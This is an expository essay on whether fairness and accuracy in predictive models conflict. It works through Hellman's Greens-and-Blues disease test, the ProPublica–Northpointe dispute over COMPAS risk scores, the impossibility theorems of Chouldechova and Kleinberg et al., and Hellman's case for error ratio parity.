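# Can fairness and accuracy be aligned? Hellman's argument and the abstraction traps

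## How predictions go wrong, and the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field that spans computer science, law and philosophy, study whether predictive models treat people fairly. Courts, banks, employers and hospitals use such models to help decide whom to release, lend to, hire or treat. Many researchers in the field have assumed that a model which treats groups more equally must also make more mistakes. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes this assumption as general practice, whatever measures of fairness and accuracy a study uses.

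Two lines of argument challenge the assumption. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that making algorithms more accurate overall would reduce an unfairness in how their errors fall on different groups. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors argue that fairness is a property of whole social systems, including their people, institutions and rules, and that nobody can assess it by inspecting a model alone. Both arguments rely on terms for prediction errors and belong to a debate that developed in 2016 around COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

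### Models, scores and thresholds

A predictive model is a rule that uses facts about a case to guess something nobody has observed yet. Usually a computer finds the rule by searching past cases for patterns. Castro illustrates this with dogs in *Just Machines*. Someone who cannot tell Boston Terriers from French Bulldogs goes to a park with an expert and records each dog's height, weight, and breed, as named by the expert. The short, heavy dogs are mostly French Bulldogs, so the learner picks a cutoff for height and another for weight, and classifies every dog below the first and above the second as a French Bulldog. This rule correctly classifies all 23 of the recorded terriers and 13 of the 18 bulldogs.

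The breed in the notebook is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to reproduce. The target is what the designers choose to predict, which may differ from what they care about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no record of all crimes exists. Designers of risk tools therefore generally predict arrests, which depend on policing as well as the defendant's conduct.

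Many models return a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome. To act on it, someone has to pick a threshold and treat everyone above it as positive. ("Positive" means that the model predicts the trait, even though this is bad news for a defendant or a patient.) A lower threshold catches more of the people who have the trait but also flags more of those who lack it. The choice of threshold therefore depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, which data can't settle.

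### Hellman's disease test

To show what the mistakes look like, Hellman invents a society of Greens and Blues and a medical test for a disease. A hundred people from each group take the test. Statisticians call a table that sets the predictions against the truth a confusion table:

| Test result | Greens, sick | Greens, healthy | Blues, sick | Blues, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
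| Negative | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

Among the Greens, 60 sick people test positive (true positives) and 6 test negative (false negatives), while 20 healthy people test positive (false positives) and 14 test negative (true negatives). All the usual measures are ratios calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | sick people ÷ everyone | 66/100 = .66 | 38/100 = .38 |
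| Accuracy | correct results ÷ all results | 74/100 = .74 | 73/100 = .73 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ all positive results | 60/80 = .75 | 16/21 = .76 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | true negatives ÷ all negative results | 14/20 = .70 | 57/79 = .72 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ all healthy people | 20/34 = .59 | 5/62 = .08 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | false negatives ÷ all sick people | 6/66 = .09 | 22/38 = .58 |

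Accuracy is nearly the same for the two groups, and so are the predictive values. Given a positive result, a doctor can be about 75% sure that the patient is sick, whether the patient is Green or Blue. The test therefore has approximate predictive parity, meaning that a given prediction is about equally likely to be right for either group.

A patient on her way to the clinic has a different concern, namely how likely the test is to be wrong about her. If she is healthy and Green, the chance of a false alarm is 59%. If she is healthy and Blue, it is 8%. For sick people the disadvantage runs the other way, since the test misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. Error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, fails badly here. The test makes about as many mistakes with the Greens as with the Blues, 26 and 27 per hundred, but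 most of the Greens' mistakes are false alarms and most of the Blues' are missed cases. (Hellman's own measure of fairness starts from that imbalance.)

The false positive rate is ordinarily the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone with a positive prediction. This gives 20/80, or .25, for the Greens and 5/21, or .24, for the Blues, so the disparity almost disappears. The entry's definition is equivalent to one minus the positive predictive value, which predictive parity already equalises.

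Two other measures are common. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive the positive prediction. The disease test falls far short of this, since 80% of Greens and 21% of Blues test positive. Calibration, which applies to scores rather than yes-or-no results, requires that scores match how often the outcome occurs in each group, so a score of 70% should be followed by the outcome in 70% of cases.

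### What ProPublica found and what Northpointe replied

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, builds the scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in the others from criminal records. Race is not among the questions. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

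In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited a COMPAS assessment when sentencing Eric Loomis to eight years and six months. The state had charged Loomis with driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from police. He appealed, and in 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score if reports containing it carried written cautions. According to the text of the ruling in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), one caution must state that some studies had raised the question of whether such scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.

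That question had become public in May 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide on pretrial release. *Machine Bias* opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter; Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools. Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and Borden had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, but COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Over the next two years Borden faced no new charges, while Prater broke into a warehouse and went to prison.

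Two cases prove little about a tool that scored thousands of people, and the weight of the charge rests on the statistics. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor ordinance violations, and they treated medium and high scores alike as a prediction of reoffending. For black and white defendants with two years of follow-up, the results were these:

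| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48%, than for black defendants, at 28%. After controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica still found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

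Northpointe answered in July 2016 that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could interpret the score in much the same way for both groups. The company attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different score distributions, which it saw as a natural result of unbiased scoring. ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 59% of black defendants, though 51% were arrested again, and to 35% of white defendants, though 39% were, so it overestimated risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

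Castro remarks that both sides had the facts right. They used the same four numbers for each group but divided by different totals. Northpointe started from the predictions and measured how often they came true, which is the doctor's perspective in Hellman's example. ProPublica started from what people went on to do and measured how often the score had been wrong about them, which is the patient's perspective.

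The scores were only approximately "equally predictive", though. Among defendants with low scores, 65% of black and 71% of white defendants were not rearrested, a wider gap than the one for flagged defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a reanalysis that tracks how long defendants went before rearrest, also found a racial difference in the low-risk group but detected none in the medium- and high-risk groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had built their dataset that raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica relied on.

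The 61% figure that ProPublica reported for COMPAS is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants whom police later arrested. ProPublica described it as how often COMPAS was right, and many people have repeated it as the score's accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, including low scores. Calculated from ProPublica's tables, it is 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

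### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Four teams of scholars, working separately, concluded that no score can satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe as long as the racial groups have different rates of rearrest. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported their conclusion within months of the investigation.

The shortest demonstration comes from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the measures together in one equation, where p is a group's base rate:

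**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any yes-or-no prediction that yields at least one true positive. The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of people with the trait for each person without it. Multiplying by (1 − FNR) counts only the people with the trait whom the test identifies, which gives the number of true positives per person without the trait. The remaining factor, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of false positives for each true positive. The product of all three factors is therefore the number of false positives per person without the trait, which is the false positive rate.

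For the Greens, p/(1 − p) is 66/34, or 1.94. With a PPV of .75, the middle factor is .25/.75, or .33. The test catches 60 of 66 sick Greens, so the last factor is .91. The product is .59, the same as the 20/34 in the table.

Suppose that a designer improves the test for the Blues until it matches the Greens' positive predictive value of .75 and their false negative rate of .09. The base rates still differ. For the Blues p/(1 − p) is 38/62, or .61, and the equation gives a false positive rate of .19. Healthy Greens would still get false alarms three times as often as healthy Blues, and the designer has nothing left to adjust. Suppose instead that the designer gives the Blues both of the Greens' error rates. Then a positive result would be right for only 49% of Blues, against 75% of Greens, because there are fewer sick Blues to find and more healthy ones to flag by mistake. As long as the base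 rates differ, the designer can't make all three measures equal for this test.

In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova concludes that, given those rates and roughly equal predictive values, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable. Choosing another threshold does not help. The imbalance remains even if only scores above 7 count as high risk, as some critics thought they should. Such a high cut-off also misses more reoffenders, and the estimates she cites put the cost of missing one at 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm.

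Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a parallel result for scores that have no threshold. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the trait must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. The last two conditions generalise equal error rates. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, in which case a tool could meet them trivially by giving everybody the same score. Even a score that nearly meets all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as computers.

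Chouldechova's equation allows one exception that the theorem does not. If a test never flags a healthy person, its PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Such a test could miss the same share of sick people in both groups, and so have equal PPVs and equal error rates without being perfect. A negative result would still be less reassuring in the group with more sick people. A risk score for defendants is also very unlikely to avoid false alarms entirely.

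Later work has mostly extended the result. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports proofs that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible, and that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), however, shows that predictive parity and error rate balance can both hold in a model where people adjust their behavior to the consequences of a classification. This requires members of different groups to face different rewards or penalties for the same classification. In a courtroom, a black and a white defendant with the same risk rating would face different consequences, which few people would consider fairer.

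A more basic objection is that the theorems concern statistics, while fairness is a moral notion. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory." They are right that the proofs cannot establish which measure, if any, captures what people owe one another, but a court that wants both equalities still cannot have them.

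### A conflict between fairness measures is not a conflict with accuracy

These theorems prove that one proposed measure of fairness conflicts with another, not that fairness reduces accuracy. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), by Richard Berk and colleagues, distinguishes the two conflicts, noting that kinds of fairness can conflict with one another and with accuracy. The literature often conflates them. Even Hellman, in the footnote supporting the claim that it is impossible to equalise both measures, cites Berk's discussion of the trade-off with accuracy alongside the papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

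A different test for the Greens and Blues might miss 26.5% of sick people and wrongly flag 26.5% of healthy people in both groups. It would be right about 73.5% of each group, and Hellman's test is right about the same share of the 200 people overall. The new test would have error rate balance but not predictive parity, since a positive result would be correct for 84% of Greens and 63% of Blues. A hospital that switched from Hellman's test to this one would lose predictive parity and gain error rate balance, with no change in overall accuracy.

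Whether there is a fairness-accuracy trade-off depends on whether anyone could build the new test from the same medical data. A trade-off exists when no available model improves a stated measure of fairness without lowering accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) states this formally as a comparison across all the models the designers could use. There is a trade-off if the best accuracy within a set limit on unfairness is lower than the best accuracy without that limit. The result depends on the available models and the chosen measure, and neither impossibility theorem determines it.

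In the COMPAS data, the accuracy lost by equalizing false positive rates depends largely on whether predictive parity is also required. Suppose a county wants to lower the false positive rate for black defendants from 45% to the white rate of 23%. If it also requires that flagged defendants of both races be equally likely to reoffend, with the PPV at the white level of 59%, then by Chouldechova's calculation the false negative rate for black defendants must rise from 28% to around 70%. On ProPublica's counts, their accuracy would fall from 64% to about 54%. The loss is far smaller if the county gives up predictive parity, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants, and ProPublica reported that the share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and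 rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Those percentages again appear to be positive predictive values. Putting 69% and a false positive rate of 23% into the equation gives black defendants a false negative rate of about 51%, close to the white rate of 48%, and an accuracy of 62 or 63%. Equalizing error rates alone would then have lowered accuracy for black defendants by a point or two, and most of the ten-point loss under the first policy came from also requiring predictive parity.

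## When fairness must cost accuracy

A short argument explains why a fairness rule so often costs some accuracy. Suppose that a hospital picks the most accurate of all the tests it could use, and then adopts a rule that the test must have the same false positive rate for Greens and Blues. The rule can strike tests off the list but cannot add any, so the best test left is at most as accurate as the best test on the original list. If M is the set of available models, F is the part of M that satisfies the rule, and A(m) is the accuracy of a model m, then:

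**max A(m) over F ≤ max A(m) over M**

The two sides are equal if one of the most accurate models already satisfies the rule. Otherwise accuracy falls.

The argument is hard to dispute, since it depends only on F being part of M and would hold just as well for a pointless rule. But it compares models under fixed conditions:

- population: both models make predictions about the same people, so the base rates stay the same
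- labels: the same records count as the truth for both
- target: both predict the same quantity, such as arrest within two years
- inputs: both use the same facts about each person
- class of models: the designers choose from the same set of possible rules throughout
- measure of accuracy: both face the same yardstick, with the same weight on each kind of mistake

If a county changes what it predicts, or a hospital adds a blood marker to its test, the argument no longer applies, and accuracy and fairness may improve together. The argument also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, which depends on the fairness measure and on how good the predictions already are.

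### Perfect and imperfect tests

A test that was never wrong would have false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups, so it would satisfy error rate balance without losing accuracy. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this measure equalized odds and recommend it partly because a perfect test satisfies it. They criticize demographic parity because it rules out the perfect test whenever base rates differ. A perfect test for the disease in Hellman's example would flag 66% of Greens and 38% of Blues, and the hospital could equalize those shares only by giving some patients a result it knew to be wrong. Hardt and colleagues write that a predictor which matches the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory," but this is persuasive only if the outcomes are recorded accurately.

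Real tests make mistakes, and equalizing their error rates across groups can also reduce accuracy. Hardt and colleagues give a method for calculating this loss. They take an existing predictor, let a decision maker randomly override its results at different rates for each group, and calculate which overrides equalize the error rates with the smallest loss.

Suppose the hospital knows only each patient's group and result on Hellman's test. To equalize the error rates with the least loss of accuracy, it would have to disregard 31% of the Greens' positive results and treat 35% of the Blues' negative results as positive. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 38%. Healthy Greens and sick Blues would be misdiagnosed less often, but the hospital would miss 38% of sick Greens instead of 9%, and wrongly diagnose 40% of healthy Blues instead of 8%. Accuracy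 would fall by about 12 points in each group.

For demographic parity, the cheapest policy leaves the Greens alone and treats 59 of the 79 Blues with negative results as positive, so that 80% of each group counts as positive. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy compares as follows:

| | No fairness rule | Error rate balance | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's test | 73.5% | 61% | 60% |
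| Perfect test | 100% | 100% | 86% |

With a mediocre test, enforcing either fairness measure reduces accuracy by about the same amount. With a perfect test, error rate balance no longer reduces accuracy, but demographic parity still does. The figures in the first row also depend on the hospital seeing only a yes or a no. If it had the underlying measurement, it could adjust the threshold for each group and override the borderline cases, which would usually reduce accuracy less than overriding results at random.

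### The minimum error under demographic parity

The 86% in the table follows from a bound that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for all predictors that satisfy demographic parity. Call the share of each group that tests positive q. Of 100 Greens, 66 are sick. If the test flags fewer than 66 of them, it must miss at least the difference, and if it flags more, it must flag at least that many healthy people. So the Greens' error rate is at least the distance between q and .66. By the same reasoning, the Blues' error rate is at least the distance between q and .38. Wherever q lies, those two distances add up to at least .28, the difference between the base rates:

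**Greens' error rate + Blues' error rate ≥ |.66 − .38| = .28**

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 14% or more. If the groups are the same size, the average error is also at least 14%.

A designer with a perfect test can reach this minimum in several ways. Flagging 52% of each group means missing 14 sick Greens and wrongly flagging 14 healthy Blues. Flagging 66% of each group means no mistakes about the Greens and 28 about the Blues, so the average error is the same. The choice matters more when one group is small. If Greens made up 90% of the population, flagging 66% of each group would produce an overall error of only 2.8%, all of it among the Blues. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can be low in this way even when the error for a minority is high.

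Relaxing demographic parity lowers the minimum sum of the two error rates but doesn't eliminate it. If the hospital tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' positive rates, the two error rates must still add up to at least 18%.

The bound holds for any inputs and any algorithm, but an imperfect test's error rate may already be above it. Hellman's test gets 26.5% of patients wrong, well above 14%, so the bound alone can't show that demographic parity would make this test worse. The loss in the table comes from how little the hospital knows about each patient.

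### How the inputs shape the frontier

Available models vary in fairness and accuracy, so a designer can choose a degree of fairness between full equality and none. Many models are both less fair and less accurate than some other model. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, set these aside and study the rest, which they call the fairness-accuracy frontier. A designer who starts from a model on the frontier cannot improve both fairness and accuracy at once.

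They describe each model by two numbers, the error rate in each group. A change makes the model more accurate if it lowers both error rates, and fairer if it narrows the gap between them. (By this measure Hellman's test is almost perfectly fair. Other losses can replace the error rate, such as false positives alone.)

Liang and colleagues prove that the shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are "group-balanced" or "group-skewed." Inputs are group-balanced when each group has a lower error rate than the other under the rule that suits it best. In their example, a lender looks at how often borrowers change address. Frequent moves might reflect new opportunities for high-income borrowers but evictions for low-income borrowers. A rule that counts moves in a borrower's favor suits the first group, and the opposite rule suits the second. Switching between the rules makes predictions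 better for one group and worse for the other, so the conflict is between the groups.

Inputs are group-skewed when one group has a lower error rate than the other even under the rule that is best for the other group. This can happen if a hospital keeps more accurate records for its richer patients. In an example from the paper, half of the Reds and half of the Blues have some trait, and a test for it gives the correct result for three quarters of the Reds and two thirds of the Blues. Following the test is the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 25% for the Reds and 33% for the Blues. No rule using this test can lower the Blues' error, so the gap can close only if the Reds' error rises.

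How far it must rise depends on whether the rule can use group membership. If it can, the designer overrides some of the Reds' results until their error rate also reaches 33%, and the Blues' rate does not change. If it cannot, every override applies to both groups. Each one raises the Reds' error rate more, because their results were more reliable, but the two rates do not meet until both reach 50%, at which point the designer is ignoring the test altogether. The base rates in this example are equal, so the impossibility theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues do not apply. The conflict arises entirely because the test is more informative about one group.

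A policy that raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap between them can therefore be justified only if the inputs are group-skewed. With group-balanced inputs, some other policy is always at least as fair and more accurate. Even with skewed inputs, the policy appeals only to someone who cares enough about equality to accept losses for both groups. Some people accept such losses in other settings. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose more equal allocations that left everyone with less.

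Under this result, a hospital no longer has to consider harming both groups for the sake of equality if it can collect new information that turns skewed inputs into balanced ones. The theory does not predict how often real inputs are skewed. Of the two healthcare datasets the authors checked, one was skewed and the other was on the borderline, where the best rule for each group gave both groups the same error rate.

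### The cost of fairness in Broward County

The best-known attempt to measure the trade-off used ProPublica's own data. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine a county that wants to prevent violent crime by released defendants without detaining too many people. If every detention has the same cost and every violent crime does the same harm, the county should detain exactly those defendants whose risk exceeds a single threshold, the same for everyone. They prove that a county which also wants demographic parity or equal false positive rates does best with a separate threshold for each race. It must then release some defendants from one group who are riskier than some it detains from the other.

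To estimate how much this would matter, they looked at which of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County were arrested for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model because COMPAS was not designed for that county. The model did not use race, and adding race did not improve its predictions. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Every policy they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored as medium or high risk. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

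| Fairness rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures measure public safety, not accuracy, but the two are closely related here. Because the number of detainees is fixed, releasing one more person who goes on to offend means detaining one more person who would not have, which adds two mistakes. The percentages are relative, so if 10% of all defendants committed a violent crime after release under the single threshold, a 9% increase would raise that share to 10.9% and lower accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean enough additional crimes to concern a county.

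Corbett-Davies and colleagues also defend the single threshold as a form of equality, since it holds every defendant to the same standard. But in their data it would have detained 32% of the black defendants who were not later arrested for violence, and 14% of the white ones. Equal base rates would not necessarily solve the problem. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a single threshold will generally still detain different shares of them.

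The study is strong evidence that a trade-off existed in this county's data, under the conditions it held fixed. It treats arrest as the measure of crime and detention as the only way to prevent crime, although it mentions social services and supervision outside jail as alternatives. Its calculation also leaves out the long-term effects of detaining people.

### When a constraint harms the people it should protect

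A loss of overall accuracy might be acceptable if it benefited disadvantaged groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that fairness constraints often make members of those groups worse off. Their main example is screening for Type 2 diabetes, which affects about one in ten Americans. Screening has drawbacks, such as time off work, and earlier research suggests that it benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. They estimated risk from the age, body mass index and race or ethnicity of 18,000 people in a national health survey.

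A risk threshold of 1.5% for everyone would screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of black patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group instead, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Many Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would then miss a worthwhile test, while white patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would take a test that wasn't worthwhile. Equalizing the false negative rates has a similar effect. Under the common threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%, but would miss more Asian patients with diabetes.

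Leaving race and ethnicity out of the model also harms some patients, because the model then underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would undergo one they would be better off without. A follow-up, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), found that the harm is smaller than these figures suggest. The patients whose recommendation changes have a risk close to the threshold, where screening brings little net benefit or harm.

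None of these policies maximizes accuracy, meaning the share of correct predictions. If doctors screen 85% of people and about 10% have diabetes, the screening decision can match the patient's condition in at most about a quarter of cases. Doctors accept that because an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than a missed diagnosis. The constraints here reduce patients' welfare, which depends on accurate estimates of risk but is not the same as accuracy.

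The diabetes example also favors the argument because a patient and a doctor want the same decision, while a defendant and a court often do not. Raising the detention threshold for black defendants would spare some of them jail, but any further crimes they committed would harm victims, some of whom might also be black. The diabetes figures don't show who would bear that harm.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not claim that the most efficient policy is always best. In a simulation, a city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents, and the black residents live farther away on average. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed court dates yields 730 additional appearances and gives about 30% of the rides to black residents. Giving black residents half of the rides yields 710. Of the 144 Americans they surveyed about this choice, only 19% preferred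 the most efficient allocation, and the most common choice was an equal split. Someone who regards equal treatment as an end in itself may find 20 fewer appearances acceptable, but a constraint valued only for its results has failed if it leaves the protected group worse off.

### Where the debate stands

Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent in prediction or depends on circumstances, according to Kinney's *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025), which cites a 2025 survey by Li and Li. Kinney proposes scoring each algorithm by a weighted sum of its accuracy and fairness, after converting each measure into a scale of how much a person values it. He argues that the weights are a matter for moral and political deliberation. On COMPAS, he found that changing the fairness scale was enough to reverse which of two people rated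 the algorithm higher, one who cared only about equal error rates or one who cared only about accuracy.

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) makes the broadest recent case for an inherent trade-off. The paper traces unequal performance to uncertainty in the task, limited data, and models too simple to capture the patterns in one group. Uncertainty in the task leads to a simple bound. If two groups must have equal average loss, the overall loss cannot be lower than the harder-to-predict group's loss under the best unconstrained rule. In the example of the Reds and Blues, this means an error of at least one third for both groups. The result about limited data is less convincing. Than presents it as proof that learning from a finite sample creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists, but the bound requires only that the ratio of the two groups' losses be at least a quarter in the worst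 case, and equal losses satisfy it because their ratio is 1.

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) accept that a trade-off is inevitable once designers have the most accurate model possible and it still treats groups unequally, but they doubt that most institutions are anywhere near that point. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, which tends to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Using data on 26 million sales, they simulated what would happen if assessors took more features of each property into account. Accuracy improved in most cases, and in more than 99% of those, the tax also became fairer, meaning that owners of cheaper homes paid a less disproportionate share. It is unknown whether these models would eventually reach a frontier, where any further gain in accuracy made the tax less fair.

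## Why Hellman looks at the balance of errors

Different measures of fairness reduce accuracy by different amounts, and mathematics cannot settle which measure is worth the loss. Hellman makes a moral case for a measure she calls error ratio parity, which requires the ratio of false positives to false negatives to be the same in every group. Her disease test falls far short of this, with many false alarms for Greens and missed cases for Blues. Before defending error ratio parity, she argues against predictive parity, the measure Northpointe cited in defense of COMPAS.

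### What to believe and what to do

The case against predictive parity has four steps:

1. How often a prediction turns out right determines how strongly to believe it.
2. What to do depends on that belief and also on how bad each possible mistake would be.
3. Fairness between groups usually concerns what institutions do to people, not what they believe about them.
4. Predictive parity is therefore poorly suited to measuring fairness.

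Hellman supports the second step with two examples. In one, Leslie finds a live bat in the house she shares with her baby daughter. The pediatrician thinks the bat probably didn't bite the baby and probably didn't have rabies, but recommends rabies shots anyway because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. The doctor believes the baby is healthy but acts as if she might not be.

In the other example, John is accused of punching Bill, and Sue, a juror, is 75% sure that he did it. If this is a criminal trial, she should vote to acquit, since she has a reasonable doubt. If Bill is suing John for damages, she should find John liable, since it is more likely than not that he threw the punch. Her belief is the same in both cases, but the law demands more confidence in a criminal trial because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, while in a civil suit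 the two mistakes are about equally bad.

Decision theory combines belief and cost in a formula for the threshold. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a general version, which reduces to this if correct decisions cost nothing:

**threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is .5, the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take him to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about .91. Sue's 75% falls between these two thresholds. In the bat case, if missing a case of rabies is 10,000 times as bad as giving needless shots, the doctor should treat any baby whose risk is above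 about one in 10,000.

The examples establish the second step, but the formula limits what follows from it. The doctor can act on a rough probability only because the threshold is so low. In most decisions the probability matters as much as the harm from each kind of error, so a mistaken belief about it leads to mistaken treatment. Long imagines that a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. Judges who do not know this and detain everyone with a score of 8 or more are in effect using a lower threshold for black defendants. Hellman can accept this. She concedes that unequal predictive accuracy might be unfair, but insists that how the inaccuracy works matters, and here the score overstates black defendants' risk.

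Other philosophers reject the third step because they think a belief can itself wrong someone. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, alludes to an incident in 1995, when the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club and a woman asked him to fetch her coat. It may be objectionable to believe that a black man is a member of staff because most black men in the building are, even if the belief never leads to a rude request. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone go further, arguing, according to the MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, that a model which performs differently for disadvantaged groups can deserve moral criticism whatever its later effects. Hellman notes that some philosophers let the harm from errors affect belief as well as action, and replies that this would only strengthen the case for attending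 to errors. Her reply does not answer Lazar and Stone, who think the gap in performance can itself be a wrong.

### The exam that measures men less well

Hellman tests her view on a case where a prediction is less reliable for one group. A professor can set essay questions, multiple-choice questions or a mixture. Essays would measure men's knowledge better, and multiple choice would measure women's better. The professor makes the exam 75% multiple choice, so grades reflect women's knowledge more reliably than men's.

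Hellman argues that whether this is unfair to men depends on the direction of the mistakes. The exam might give men better grades than they deserve, or worse grades, or both equally often. If it errs in men's favor, many poorly prepared men get good grades. A well-prepared man still loses something, since employers cannot distinguish him from those men. But if employers do not know which candidates are men, they cannot distinguish a well-prepared woman from those men either. Well-prepared students of both sexes can complain that a better exam was possible. That complaint is about the choice of exam, not about how men are treated relative to women, and Hellman doubts that anybody has a right to the best available test.

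Her answer depends on employers not knowing a candidate's sex. If they know it, and know that men's good grades are less reliable, they can discount those grades, and a well-prepared man then loses out to a woman who knows no more than he does. A judge usually sees the defendant, so unequal reliability in court could harm one group in particular. Still, the example shows that we cannot tell who gains and who loses from a gap in reliability alone.

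### From thresholds to error ratios

In Part II, Hellman asks whether an algorithm treats the people it scores in one group fairly compared with those it scores in another. She sets aside whether each person gets what they are due regardless of how others are treated, and postpones discussing the effects on people the algorithm doesn't score.

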